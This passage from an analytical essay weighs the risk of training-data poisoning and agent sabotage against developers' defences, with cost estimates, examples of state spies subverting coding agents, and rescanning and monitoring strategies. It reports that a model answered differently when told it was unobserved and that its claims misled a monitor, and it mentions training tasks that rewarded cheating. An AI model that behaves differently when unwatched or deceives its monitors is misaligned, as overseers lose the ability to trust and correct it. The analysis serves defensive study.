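This is a poor objection to the argument about recklessness, which does not depend on the agent having a secret plan. It also assumes that investigators can tell what an agent is trying to do, which Anthropic found difficult. Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements did not match its internal state. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

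Breakthrough Journal's writers think agents can be dangerous even without motives of their own. They write that governments and criminals can use these tools to do harm, and that software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage. Their scepticism therefore counts against the worry that agents will commit sabotage of their own accord, but not against the worry that people will misuse them.

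### Whether the attack is worth the trouble

A criminal who wants passwords can steal them today, whereas one who poisons training data must wait for a developer to use the data and for a trigger to appear, with a high chance that nothing will happen. An attempt with probability *p* of earning *V* is worth making only if it costs less than *pV*. With the 0.15 per cent chance from the earlier example and a prize of $1 million, that limit is $1,500. For a malicious software package with a 5 per cent chance of earning $100,000, the limit is $5,000, and the money would arrive within days. A criminal choosing between the two would pick the package, as someone apparently did with Microsoft's agent toolkit in November 2026.

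Agents reduce the need to choose. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network cost $168, and Li and colleagues' agent wrote 100 poisoned examples and trained a model on them for about 32 cents. If a whole attempt cost a few hundred dollars, both attacks would be profitable in this example. But those figures exclude the operator's time, failed attempts to find a way in and the risk of arrest, so the real cost would be higher, and the objection is probably still right for most criminals.

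It is less convincing for a government, which can wait and may want something that a stolen password can't provide. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, imagine spies who make a rival's coding agent write flawed software. Waiting can also make an attack more useful, because a model trained next year will probably be more capable than today's, and its users may trust it with more of their systems.

The delay would not deter an agent whose purpose was to sabotage a later model. Such an agent may also have fewer alternatives than a human spy, who can bribe an employee or meet someone in person.

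### Whether developers and their agents can stop it

Large AI companies are selective about what they train on, so an attacker first has to get poisoned data past that selection. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* reports Anthropic's view that defenders have the advantage against poisoning because they can recheck both the data and the finished model.

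Anthropic's systems have become harder to break into from outside. According to Anthropic, a security effort that began in April 2026 cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. The company's computing clusters now block outgoing connections by default, and an automated reviewer checks changes to infrastructure code. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Measures like these would have made several of the break-ins elsewhere more difficult.

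Checking the training material itself has gone less smoothly. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the task sets for problems such as rewarding cheating, and put them back only after fixing them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer than they should have been. Deliberate poisoning would probably be harder to spot, because these were mistakes by the company's own staff and nobody had tried to disguise them.

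Restricting access also does little against an agent that a company has authorised to write training data. Many developers are much smaller than Anthropic, and a company that fine-tunes a model downloaded from a public site relies on the security of everyone who previously worked on that model.

Defenders can use agents too. An agent can read every example in a dataset too large for people to read, and Microsoft says leading agents can find Lazarus edits in a model's weights. If both sides have equally good agents, improvements in agents don't obviously favour the attacker.

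Adding more agents to the defence helps only if they make different mistakes. Ten independent checks that each catch 20 per cent of poisoned documents would together catch about 89 per cent. Ten copies of one model might all miss the same documents and still catch only 20 per cent. An attacker who can use the same model can also rewrite the poisoned documents until they pass. Agents that monitor other agents can also be misled by them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5's claims about a simulation had misled one of its monitors.

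Defenders gain one advantage over time, because an attacker usually can't improve a poisoned document after a developer has copied it, while the developer can rescan the data whenever a better model comes out. Rescanning would catch more of the poison before each new training run. For a model already in use, it would help only if the developer was willing to withdraw or retrain the model.
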